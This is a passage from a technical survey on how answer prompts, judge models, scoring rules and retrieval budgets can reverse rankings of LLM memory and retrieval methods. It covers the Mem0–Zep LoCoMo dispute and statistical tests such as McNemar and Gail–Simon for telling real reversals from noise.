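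In six combinations of model and claim set, switching formats never produced a statistically clear reversal in the order of BM25 and the reranker, but the test could not show that the order is stable either. The reranker had a clear average lead in only two combinations, both on FEVER claims, by 4.0 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. With Qwen, the lead typically varied by about 2.5 points between formats, but the uncertainty range for that figure is 0.1 to 5.7.

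Du also simulated a reader using such a comparison to choose a retriever. In one setting, choosing by a single format gave a different winner than choosing by the average of all eight in a third of the trials. But using the single format did not materially reduce accuracy in any setting. This would be expected when two methods are nearly tied, because the format may then decide which one wins, and accuracy is about the same either way.

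These formats are a mild test, because they change neither the reading instructions nor the rule on abstaining. The scoring was also artificial, since Du compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. When the models wrote freely instead, up to 79% of one model's answers were unusable.

Ding and colleagues made a much larger change by adding a step between retrieval and the final answer prompt. The step identifies the kind of question, has a language model extract the relevant details, does date arithmetic and counting in code, and drafts an answer. They tested it on five memory systems, reusing each system's saved retrieval results and keeping the final answer prompt the same. On LongMemEval-S, all five systems improved, by 2.75 to 9.25 points. Mem0 had been tied with Zep at 47.25% but gained the least, so the new step should put Zep ahead.

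Ding and colleagues attribute Mem0's small gain to the fact that most of its errors come from evidence the search never returned. That fits the formula, in which better use of the evidence (Δ*u*) helps only on the share *r* of questions where the search returned it. The experiment does not isolate the effect of wording, since the added step makes extra model calls and runs code. But it shows that giving every system the same help with reading can change the gaps between them by up to 6.5 points.

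Few studies compare several memory systems while varying only the answer prompt. *MemTrace* (2026) compares 13 systems and includes variants that stress the prompts, but it presents these as configuration checks, separate from its main results. There is much more evidence about how prompts affect rankings of language models.

### Rankings of language models as an analogy

Three studies test whether changing the prompt affects the ranking of language models that answer the same questions without retrieval. They are only an analogy for rankings of retrieval methods. Their results seem to disagree because each study changed something different.

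*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks around the prompt, or by paraphrasing. A single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a swap between two adjacent models, so the rank correlations are more informative. One such swap among six models gives a Spearman's rho of 0.94. In prompts without worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave an average rho of 0.87 to 0.91, while quotation marks and line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, about the same as moving one model three places.

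Paraphrases did less harm. They lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about a point at most, although GPT-5 lost almost 6 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the reordering may be due to chance. Most of the alterations also imitate careless writing by users, and a researcher who writes an answer prompt can avoid typos.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made the kind of change a careful researcher might make. They ranked 11 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Removing the subject's name from the instructions, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", kept Kendall's tau above 0.9. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, so no more than two of them changed order. (The paper defines its measure as (tau + 1)/2, but the published accuracies reproduce a printed value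 only with ordinary tau.)

Changes to the format affected the rankings far more. Shuffling the answer options on three of the subjects lowered tau to 0.56, which means about 12 reversed pairs. Replacing the letters A to D with unusual symbols, or changing how the program reads the model's choice, also reordered the models substantially.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They wrote 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks. They first scored the answers with the usual rigid methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and then had a language model judge written answers. The table gives the average rho between the model rankings from any two templates, for the same four open-weight models in both columns:

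| | Rigid scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With rigid scoring, a model loses marks when a template leads it to phrase a correct answer in an unexpected way. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, rho was 0.96 with both kinds of scoring.

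The judge did not remove all the instability. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, suggests why averages can be steady when single answers are not. Over half of the variation in his tests came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular question, and a single template was rarely best for every question. Such effects partly cancel out over 1,540 LoCoMo questions, but much less over the 30 preference questions in LongMemEval-S.

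Prompt wording probably affects rankings of retrieval methods less than rankings of models. Each model responds differently to a template, but a comparison of retrieval methods uses the same answer model for every method, so much of the template's effect raises or lowers all the scores together. Wording can still change the ranking when its effect depends on the retrieved text, for example when the prompt describes a list of dated facts and one method returns raw conversation. Most memory comparisons also use a language-model judge, which removes the main source of instability that Hua and colleagues found.

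### A procedure for prompts

**Prompts should be final before the researcher sees any test scores.** The researcher tries out prompts only on a set of development questions and saves the final wording before running the rest. Ding and colleagues used 20% of the questions for development. They split LoCoMo by whole conversations, so that nothing learned from a conversation during development could help with test questions about it. They then picked their final programs by the scores on the remaining 80%, which makes the reported scores slightly too high. A stricter design would make that choice on the development questions too.

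Every method, including plain retrieval and the full history, should get the same number of tuning attempts on the same development questions. These two are easy to leave on a default prompt. Testing each method twice, once with a plain answer prompt that all methods share and once with its own best prompt from development, is more informative than using only the shared prompt. If the same method wins both times, the choice of prompt did not decide the result. For embedding models, a shared instruction is risky, as the FEVER results show, so each model should get the instruction its developers recommend unless another does better on the development questions.

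**Wording and rules.** Running the comparison with several paraphrases of the answer prompt, including one with the question in a different position, tests whether the result depends on wording. The prompt also sets rules for the test: whether the model may abstain, how long its answers may be and whether it is told the question type. These rules should be the same for all methods and match the intended use. To measure the effect of a rule, a researcher can change it, rerun the comparison and report the second result separately. *SmartSearch* (2026) similarly uses two published procedures for LoCoMo and never compares scores between them.

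Benchmarks should use several paraphrases of the prompt. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave much the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100. At the prices Peng reported for putting one LoCoMo conversation in the prompt for each question, 12 runs would cost about $5 with GPT-4o-mini and $214 with Claude Opus 5.5. If the budget allows only three or four prompts, they should differ in structure as well as wording.

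**Report the mean, the spread and the order under each prompt.** Here are invented scores for two methods with five paraphrases:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 71 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 66 | 70.4 | 66 to 74 |
| Method B | 68 | 70 | 70 | 67 | 62 | 67.4 | 62 to 70 |
| Gap (A minus B) | +3 | +4 | −1 | +5 | +4 | +3.0 | −1 to +5 |

Both methods do poorly under prompt 5, and the gap between them varies less across prompts than either score does. The spread of the gap therefore compares them better than their overlapping score ranges do, and it should be reported along with the fact that A led under four of the five prompts. Testing only prompt 3 would have put B first. Giving B its best prompt and A its worst would have produced a 4-point lead for B, and readers could not have detected this without the scores for the other prompts.

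## Fixing the judge, the scored text and the retrieval budget

Comparisons that use different answer models often differ in other ways too. They may use different judges, score the whole response or only its last line, or send the model different amounts of text. Any of these differences can reverse the order of two methods, and a reader who knows only that the answer model changed will probably attribute the reversal to the model. Most checks for these effects need little computation because they reuse saved answers or retrieval results.

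### A second judge

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, tested the author's own memory system on LongMemEval-S. Ordinary code picks up to 16 chat sessions for each question, and the answer model is the only language model that writes anything, so every answer model can read the same text. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models answered this many of the 500 questions correctly:

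| Answer model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 479 |
| Grok 4.6 | 476 |
| GLM-5.3 | 471 |
| Kimi K3 | 465 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 436 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (30B) | 93 |

The models also had different tools and background instructions, and Nemotron may have failed for technical reasons, so the model alone does not explain the spread of 386 questions. No change of judge moved a score by nearly that much. But the top four models are within 14 questions of one another, close enough that changing the judge can change their order.

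When the same version of GPT-4o graded the answers that had scored 479 again, three marks changed and the total fell to 478. Chronos, the audit's main comparison, also has a published score of 478. The original one-question lead was therefore smaller than the number of marks that changed between gradings.

Chanhnourack then ran a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the same text and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 mark its answers and those of Opus as a second judge:

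| | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 470 answerable questions | 452 | 449 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 470 answerable questions | 448 | 445 |
| Opus 5, 30 false-premise questions | 27 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 30 false-premise questions | 26 | 26 |
| **Opus 5, total** | 479 | 469 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol, total** | 474 | 471 |

Both judges put Opus four questions ahead on the answerable questions, so the reversal comes entirely from the 30 false-premise questions, where the model should decline. Bias towards a judge's own family can't explain it, because Sonnet marked Opus down and both are Anthropic models. The cause may be that judges differ on whether correcting the premise and then answering anyway counts as declining. In an earlier check with GLM-5.3 as the judge, Opus had done this in three of the responses that GLM-5.3 rejected and GPT-4o accepted. Neither model's lead is statistically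 clear.

The same disagreement could reverse the ranking of two retrieval methods. A method that returns many nearly relevant passages will probably lead to more of these mixed responses, so its score will depend on how the judge grades them. Writing a rule for grading such responses and testing it on a few examples before the run removes most of the problem.

Running the judge repeatedly on one day can also miss some of its inconsistency. Chanhnourack had GPT-4o mark 144 saved answers three times in one session, and every answer got the same mark each time, but one of those marks differed from the one the same GPT-4o version had given a month before. Judging all the methods in one batch is safer than adding a new method's scores to last month's.

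### The wording of the judge's prompt

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the judge model fixed and varied the wording of its instructions. A language model wrote four paraphrases each of published judge prompts for tasks such as rating summaries and checking answers. Human annotators confirmed that the versions described the same evaluation.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when all marks match. Five runs with an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Five paraphrases of the prompt gave an average of 0.40 across the judge models, while people who worked from the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

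To see whether this changes rankings, Subasic and colleagues had one judge model score four answer models under all five prompts. On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Kendall's tau between two prompts averaged 0.18, so about 2.5 of the six pairs of models changed order on average. GPT-4o ranked from first to third depending on the prompt, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. The order never changed on a set of everyday dialogues, and tau ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 on the other three tasks.

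The marks agreed better for correctness (kappa 0.47) than for the type of rating used on the dialogues (0.28), so inconsistent marking alone does not explain the difference between SQuAD and the dialogues. The four models probably scored so close together on SQuAD that small changes in the marks reordered them. Each ranking was also based on only 100 answers per task.

Memory benchmarks are probably less sensitive to the judge prompt than these figures suggest. The SQuAD judge gave marks from 1 to 5, while most memory judges mark answers only right or wrong. On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt agreed with the consensus of the five prompts in 94.7% of cases, against 44% on tasks with a scale. Chanhnourack also found little effect from wording. Chanhnourack's judge prompt for questions about updated facts had two more sentences than the official one, and switching to the official prompt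 changed one mark out of 72.

Subasic and colleagues recommend pooling several paraphrases of the judge prompt and keeping a mark only when more than half of them agree. On three sets with human ratings, the pooled marks correlated with the human ones at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original prompt. Some of the gain may come from dropping answers on which the prompts disagreed, and some from asking the judge five times. For a judge that only marks answers right or wrong, two or three paraphrases are probably enough to show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the wording.

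### Judges that reward a style of answer

A lenient judge changes the order of the methods if it accepts wrong answers more readily when they are in one method's style. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) wrote an intentionally wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 scored LoCoMo questions. GPT-4o-mini, using a judge prompt from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of the answers with a wrong name or date but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague ones. A method that finds the right conversation but misses the detail will tend to produce vague answers, so this judge will often mark that retrieval failure as correct.

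Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, found a bias of this kind in a real comparison. One method gave GPT-4o-mini the original conversation turns, and the other gave it extracted facts. The judge scored the two methods half a point apart. Sharma then graded both answers to the 142 questions on which the judge had accepted exactly one, without knowing which method had produced each answer. By Sharma's grades, the extracted facts were ahead by 1.7 to 2.6 points, depending on how partial answers were counted. The judge had accepted short answers from the turns more readily than list-like answers from the facts.

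Checking a single pooled sample by hand would not reveal this, so the researcher needs to check a sample from each method and report the judge's agreement with people separately for each.

### Which words the program scores

Some LoCoMo comparisons use no judge and compute token-F1, a measure of shared words. If an answer of *p* words and a reference of *g* words have *m* words in common, then

F1 = 2*m* / (*p* + *g*)

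For the question about the commute, the reference "45 minutes each way" has four words. Suppose two methods both lead the model to this answer, but one response has 20 words and the other has 30. Their F1 scores are 8/24, or 0.33, and 8/34, or 0.24. A new answer model that gives longer explanations can therefore lower the scores without making more mistakes. If the program scores only the final answer line, both responses get 1.0.

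Chanhnourack's system met this problem on LoCoMo. The table shows how much token-F1 the full system gained over a plainer version that supplied fewer sessions, with 95% intervals:

| Answer model | Whole response scored | Only the answer line scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, first run | +2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.2) |
| Grok, second run | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.3) | −0.7 (−1.7 to 0.5) |

Both gains disappear when the program reads only the line that begins with "Answer:". A third run, in which a model listed only as "Luna" had to answer in a fixed format, gave +0.3 with an interval that includes zero. The author withdrew the earlier claim of an improvement. Response length is a plausible cause, but the data do not isolate its effect.

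A language-model judge has a milder version of the same weakness, because a long response has more chances to contain the right answer. In the comparison of Opus and Sol, the median response was 522 characters for Opus and 129 for Sol, and the judges read the full responses. Asking every model to put its answer on a marked line, and passing only that line to the judge, removes the difference.

The way of averaging the marks matters too. Chanhnourack compared two published LongMemEval scores, 95.4% for a system called OMEGA and 94.87% for one from Mastra. Both figures average the scores of the question types, so the 30 preference questions weigh as much as the 133 temporal ones. Counted over all 500 questions, Mastra's system has 468 right and OMEGA 466, and the order reverses. (The two systems also used different judges.)

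### Which stored item counts as a hit

Researchers can also score retrieval directly by checking whether the retrieved items include the evidence. They must decide what counts as evidence, because a memory system may store both the user's remark about the commute and a fact it extracted from that remark.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, compared three rules. The first gives credit only for the original turn, the second only for items the system derived from that turn, and the third for either. They saved the top 60 items for each question and rescored the same lists under each rule. The scores are nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the credited items stand nearer the top:

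| | Original turn only | Derived items only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Mem0 | 0.275 | 0.617 | 0.663 |
| LoCoMo, MemoryOS | 0.434 | 0.409 | 0.579 |
| LongMemEval-S, Mem0 | 0.567 | 0.435 | 0.717 |
| LongMemEval-S, MemoryOS | 0.231 | 0.730 | 0.812 |

On LoCoMo, MemoryOS scores higher than Mem0 if only the original turn counts, but Mem0 scores higher under the other two rules. On LongMemEval-S, the order is reversed under all three rules. Each system retrieved the same content regardless of the rule.

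The rule can also change an engineering decision. Panthi and Abdelfattah built stores with at most one, five or eight extracted facts per turn. With keyword search, the store with one fact per turn beat the store with five when only original turns counted, but lost to it when any linked item counted.

Giving credit for anything linked to the right turn is too generous. Panthi and Abdelfattah collected the 1,902 cases in which the original turn was missing from the list and a derived item earned the credit. Five language models judged, by majority vote, that the item fully supported the answer in 29.2% of cases, partly supported it in 39.6% and did not support it in 31.2%. For example, an extracted fact that the user likes audiobooks would earn credit for the commute question even though it leaves out the 45 minutes.

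Panthi and Abdelfattah advise researchers to credit the form of text that the deployed system will serve, and to also report the score for original turns. None of the 11 papers they checked said which stored form earned credit. *WorldMemArena* (2026) does state its rule. A retrieved item counts if its identifier matches the evidence, if it comes from the same session, or if at least three-quarters of the words overlap. The session rule is lenient, since an item from the right session may concern something else, but readers can allow for this because the paper states the rule.

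### How much text each method may return

In the experiments described here, the retrieval budget changes the ranking of methods more than the judge does. Sharma and Lall compared several methods on 778 questions from five LoCoMo conversations that they had not used in development. They published their plan before running the main tests. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, and each method supplied it with either three or twenty items, except Jev-Mem, which supplied forty in the larger setting.

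| | 3 items: correct | Tokens | 20 items: correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, embedding search | 59.9 | 130 | 76.1 | 826 |
| Turns, reranked | 77.2 | 139 | 77.6 | 496 |
| Mem0 | 68.5 | 129 | 78.7 | 839 |
| Jev-Mem (a graph of turns) | 70.6 | 162 | 80.3 | 1,987 |
| engram v2 (extracted facts, reranked) | 77.5 | 251 | 82.4 | 1,238 |

The reranked methods take the 30 items closest to the question and order them by relevance using Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options. With three items, reranked turns led Mem0 by 8.7 points and Jev-Mem by 6.6. With the larger budget, they trailed Mem0 by 1.1 points and Jev-Mem by 2.7. The answer model, the judge and the questions were the same throughout.

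Reranking matters most when the budget is small, because only the top few candidates reach the model. It added 17.4 points over plain embedding search with a budget of three items and 1.5 points with a budget of twenty. On LongMemEval-S the gains were 9.1 and 1.1 points. Sharma and Lall suggest that this explains why two papers disagree about how much ranking matters. *SmartSearch* keeps about 62 of roughly 431 candidate passages and found ranking decisive, while *Fidelity Before Structure* keeps 15 of 30 and found that reranking adds little.

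The retrieval budget can reverse the ranking of two methods on questions that have no answer. With three retrieved items, the model correctly declined 63.6% of LoCoMo's adversarial questions after plain embedding search and 54.1% after reranking. With twenty items, it declined 47.8% and 49.3%, respectively.

The reversals in the table don't compare the methods fairly, though, because "20 items" is a different amount of text for each. The reranked turns totaled only 496 tokens because the software dropped most turns that Jev rated as probably irrelevant. Sharma and Lall later tried a version that searched more widely and filled its whole allowance. It scored 81.5% with 2,000 tokens, ahead of Jev-Mem's 80.3% with 1,987. They designed this version after seeing the results and tested it on the same questions, so it is only weak evidence that the reranked turns did worse because of the unused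 space.

### Matching by tokens

An item can be a six-word fact or a long paragraph, so equal numbers of items give some methods more text than others. Sharma and Lall matched their methods by tokens in the main test. If *T*_A(*k*) is the average number of tokens that method A returns with *k* items, and the comparison method B returns *T*_B tokens at its normal setting, then A runs with

*k** = the *k* that makes |*T*_A(*k*) − *T*_B| smallest

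Three of engram v2's facts, which include quotations from the conversation, averaged 251 tokens. Three reranked turns averaged 139 tokens and six averaged 265, so the comparison used six turns to match the facts' length more closely. The turns scored 77.0% and the facts 77.5%. The plan allowed the turns a deficit of up to 5 points, and the statistical lower bound on the difference was a deficit of 3.0 points.

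Matching the number of tokens has a larger effect for plain embedding search. Embedding search trailed engram v2 by 17.6 points when both returned three items, but by 8.9 points when it returned six turns, which is about as many tokens as engram v2 returned. About half of the apparent advantage of extracted facts therefore came from the extra text. Extra text also explained much of the graph method's lead in the comparison by Han and colleagues.

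Swapping the answer model changed much less. When Llama 3.3 70B answered from the same saved text, the reranked turns scored 75.3% and engram v2 75.6%.

The researcher can choose *k** without generating any answers, by running only the retrieval for each *k* from 1 to 30 and counting tokens. The same tokenizer should be used throughout, because models split text differently. If the answer model runs its own searches, everything it reads counts towards the budget. The best method can change with the amount of text, so a comparison needs at least two matched budgets, one small and one large.

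Zep's *The Retrieval Tradeoff* shows how far the setting can move a single system. The company ran its own product on LoCoMo ten times at each of five settings, with GPT-4o-mini answering and judging:

| Facts and entity summaries returned | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 347 | 69.6 |
| 15 and 5 (roughly the default) | 756 | 77.1 |
| 20 and 20 | 1,378 | 80.1 |
| 30 and 30 | 1,997 | 80.3 |

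Scores at the lowest and highest settings differ by almost 11 points, while scores at a given setting typically varied by less than half a point between runs. Either the first row, which a rival could choose, or the last, which the company could choose, could be reported as Zep's LoCoMo score.

### Mem0 and Zep

The companies Mem0 and Zep have disputed each other's LoCoMo scores since 2025. In April of that year, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mem0* that the best version of their company's system scored about 68% and Zep scored 65.99%. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that the testers had set up its product wrongly. They had given both speakers the role of the user, so Zep treated two people as one, and had written the dates into the messages instead of the field meant for them. Zep's own run gave 75.14%.

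Zep had first claimed 84%. Tanguturi quotes the reply of Mem0's co-founder, who insisted that both the correct answers and the total must come from the first four question categories, leaving out the adversarial ones. Zep then corrected its article, saying it had miscalculated the score. Meanwhile, Mem0 had published a recount of 58.44%, according to the software company Atlan. Zep's product thus received four scores on one benchmark, from 58% to 84%.

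Newer figures are higher and no easier to compare:

| Published by | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, April 2025 | about 68 | 65.99 |
| Zep, corrected reply | about 68 (Mem0's figure) | 75.14 |
| Mem0, April 2026 | 91.6, with 6,956 tokens | 80.32, with 1,997 tokens |
| Zep, later page | 91.6, with 6,956 tokens | 94.7, with 5,760 tokens |

In its April 2026 comparison, Mem0 compared its own 91.6% with the 80.32% from Zep's budget experiment, where GPT-4o-mini had answered from less than a third as much text. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* reports that Zep leads by 3 points and that both systems had the same answer prompts and judge. But the page's score and token count for Mem0 are exactly the ones Mem0 had published, so Zep probably copied them instead of running Mem0 itself. The page also does not name the answer model.

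The 94.7% also suggests that the judge accepts answers that contradict the reference. penfieldlabs found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, so a strict judge would give a perfect system only about 93.6%.

Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) itself attributes most of the spread in published scores to the judge, the answer model and whether the system reranks its results, and it warns against reading its own table as a settled ranking. Neither company's figures can show which product is better. Showing that would require running both systems with the same answer model, judge and token budget, after each company had approved the set-up of its own product.

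### Settings to hold still

| Setting | How it moves the order | How to hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Judges differ on borderline responses, such as a corrected premise followed by an answer | Judge all methods in one batch with one dated model version; mark the saved answers again with a second judge |
| Judge prompt | Small changes in the marks reorder close methods | Fix the prompt before the test; repeat with two or three paraphrases |
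| Style of answer | A lenient judge accepts short or vague answers more readily | Check a sample from each method by hand and report the agreement for each |
| Scored text | Long responses lose word-overlap points and give a judge more to accept | Ask for a marked answer line and score only that |
| Questions and averaging | Counting adversarial questions, or averaging by type, changes the totals | Fix the list of questions in advance and report the number right out of the total |
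| Evidence credit | Credit for original turns favours some stores, and credit for derived items favours others | Credit what the answer model will read, and report the score for original turns as well |
| Retrieval budget | Equal item counts give some methods more text, and reranking helps most when few items fit | Match average tokens at two or more budgets |
| Set-up of a rival system | Wrong speaker roles or dates lower its score | Follow its developers' instructions and publish the code |

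## Telling a reversal from noise

Two methods can swap ranks by chance even when a researcher keeps every other setting fixed, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Before attributing a reversal to the answer model, the researcher needs to know how often chance alone would produce one.

### How often chance reverses an order

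Suppose two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them twice, with new questions each time. Each comparison is as likely to favour one method as the other, so the two comparisons disagree half the time. A table of evenly matched methods will therefore contain reversals even if the answer model makes no difference.

Chance reversals become rarer when one method really is better. Suppose A is truly 2 points ahead of B, and the two get different marks on 10% of the questions. Then only A is right on 6% of the questions and only B on 4%. If *δ* is the true gap, *d* the share of questions with different marks and *n* the number of questions, the measured gap has a standard error of

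SE = √((*d* − *δ*²) / *n*)

With 500 questions the standard error is 1.41 points, and a normal curve puts B ahead in 7.8% of comparisons. Two comparisons disagree when exactly one of them puts B ahead, which has a probability of 2 × 0.078 × 0.922, or about 14%. With 100 questions, B comes out ahead 26% of the time, and two comparisons disagree in 39% of cases. The same calculation for other gaps gives these chances of disagreement (per cent):

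| True gap | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,540 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 point | 47 | 36 | 19 |
| 2 points | 39 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 points | 18 | under 1 | under 1 |

These figures assume that the questions are independent, that each comparison uses new questions, and that exact ties split evenly. They also depend on how often A and B get different marks. If that happened on 30% of the questions, the 14% would rise to 33%.

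An answer-model swap usually reuses the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits chance variation into data noise, which comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from which answers the model happened to give. Rerunning the same questions redraws only the prediction noise, so chance reversals are rarer than in the table, but a repeated win is also weaker evidence of how the methods would do on other questions.

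Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Scoring four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. Scoring more answers can reduce the variance by at most two-thirds in total, because the data noise remains.

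### Testing the gap under one answer model

When two methods answer the same questions, the questions that both get right or both get wrong do not help to show which method is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. Let *b* be the number of questions that only A gets right and *c* the number that only B gets right. Then

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*  and  SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

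If the methods are equally good, each of the *b* + *c* questions is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose that out of 500 questions, method A alone is right on 30 and method B alone on 20. The gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1.41, so the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. The exact test gives p = 0.20, so A's lead could easily be due to chance. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would give a standard error of about 2.6 points for methods scoring around 80%. Miller recommends the paired analysis because it requires nothing extra.

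Chanhnourack published counts of this kind for LongMemEval-S. GPT-6.1 Sol answered each question once from the system's full selection of text and once from a baseline selection of at most ten sessions. It answered 23 questions correctly only with the full selection and 3 only with the baseline, a gap of 4 points (p < 0.001). When Claude Opus and Grok answered from the same text, 13 questions were answered correctly only by one model and 10 only by the other (p = 0.68). When Opus answered the same prompts twice, it was correct on 6 questions in only one run and on 2 in only the other.

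For a p-value below 0.05, two methods must differ on at least six questions, and if they differ on exactly six, all six must favour the same method. A split of 6 to 0 gives 0.03, and 5 to 0 gives 0.06. A lead of five or fewer questions therefore can't reach significance, however the individual questions were marked. Some published leads are this small. In *D²ACCI* (2026), two versions of a memory system differ by 0.34 points on LoCoMo, which is about five questions. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the memory product MemoryLake against three alternatives, run by the company behind it. MemoryLake led Mem0 on mathematics by 9 papers out of 40 to 8, and the report presents such leads as point estimates only.

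Two methods can differ even when the p-value is high, because the test may have had too few questions to detect the gap. Miller's formula for planning an experiment estimates the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. For methods that differ on 10% of the questions, that gap is about 4 points with 500 independent questions and 2.3 points with 1,540.

### Testing whether the gap changed

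If A leads B by *g*₁ with one answer model and by *g*₂ with another, the interaction is *g*₂ − *g*₁, and its standard error is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*ρ* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two measured gaps. If the gaps are independent and equally precise, the standard error of the interaction is √2 (about 1.4) times that of either gap. Using the same questions for both models usually makes *ρ* positive, which lowers the standard error of the interaction. The simplest way to account for this is to compute (A − B with model 2) − (A − B with model 1) for each question, then take the mean and standard error of those values.

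Suppose A leads by 2 points with one answer model and trails by 2 with another, each with a standard error of 1.41. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero. The interaction is −4 points with a standard error of 2.0, and its interval, −7.9 to −0.1, just excludes zero. The data then support the claim that the answer model affects the gap, but they do not establish which method is better with either model. *IFCMemoryBench* is an example, with overlapping intervals and a 19-point shift.

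The opposite mistake, which is more common, is to conclude that A's advantage depends on the model because its lead is significant with only one of them. Suppose A leads by 3 points with one model and by 1 point with the other, and only the first lead is significant. The two leads differ by 2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so they don't show an interaction. *RAG-Stress* (2026) warns about its own results that one interval excluding zero and another including it "is not a test of their difference".

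Interactions also take more data to detect. If two methods differ on 10% of the questions and the gaps being compared are independent, a 500-question test detects an interaction of about 5.6 points 80% of the time. Estimates from small tests can change sign when the test is repeated. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measured six interactions between parts of a retrieval pipeline on 76 questions, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. It then repeated the two strongest on 96 new questions, where one came out the same and the other changed sign.

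### Testing for a change of sign

Medical statisticians have a test for the claim that the order itself reversed. Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, developed it for treatments that may help some patients and harm others. In a comparison of methods, the answer models take the place of the patient groups. The test adds up the squared ratios of gap to standard error, separately for the answer models where A leads and those where B leads:

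*Q*⁺ = Σ (*g*/SE)² where A leads  and  *Q*⁻ = Σ (*g*/SE)² where B leads

The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, so strong evidence in one direction cannot make up for weak evidence in the other. For *K* answer models, the p-value is

p = Σ Bin(*x*; *K* − 1, ½) × P(χ²ₓ > min(*Q*⁺, *Q*⁻)), summed over *x* = 1 to *K* − 1

where Bin is the binomial probability of *x* heads in *K* − 1 coin tosses and χ²ₓ is a chi-square variable with *x* degrees of freedom. With two answer models this reduces to a simple rule. A reversal is significant at the 5% level if A's lead with one model and B's lead with the other are each at least 1.645 standard errors from zero.

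In the example with leads of +2 and −2, both sums are 2.0 and p is 0.08, so the reversal is not significant at the 5% level, although the interaction is.

A reversal needs stronger evidence when there are more answer models, because one of them is then more likely to show an opposite gap by chance. Held's (2024) program *R/gailSimon.R* includes an example with four groups, whose effects are +16.3, −11.4, −4.7 and −15.1 points, with standard errors of 7.9, 6.9, 6.1 and 5.5. *Q*⁺ is 4.3 and *Q*⁻ is 10.9, which gives p = 0.09, even though the one positive effect is more than two standard errors from zero.

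The formula assumes that each group contains different subjects, as groups of patients do, but answer models are usually tested on the same questions. With two answer models, the rule still holds as long as the two gaps tend to rise and fall together. With three or more, resampling the questions is safer.

Du applied a stricter rule to the eight answer formats. Some estimates changed sign, but a reversal counted only if two formats put different methods ahead and both intervals excluded zero, after the intervals were widened to allow for 48 gaps. Such tests miss many real reversals. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the likelihood ratio test, the type Gail and Simon developed, as biased and not very powerful. A reversal that fails the test is unproven but may still be real.

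Peng found that Mem0 beat the full history by 78% to 74% with GPT-4o-mini but lost to it by 80% to 92% with GPT-6 Luna. The gap with GPT-6 Luna is about 18 of the 152 questions and is probably real. The gap with GPT-4o-mini is six or seven questions, which is significant in a two-sided test only if at most one question favored the full history.

### Mem0 and Hindsight with three answer models

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, by Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues at Tampere University and the engineering company Etteplan, is the most complete analysis of this kind. It compared the memory systems Mem0, Hindsight and Acontext with a baseline without memory on 40 shopping tasks, each with six linked steps. The answer model saw only the background, the current step and up to three retrieved records, so it could access what it had established in earlier steps only through the memory system.

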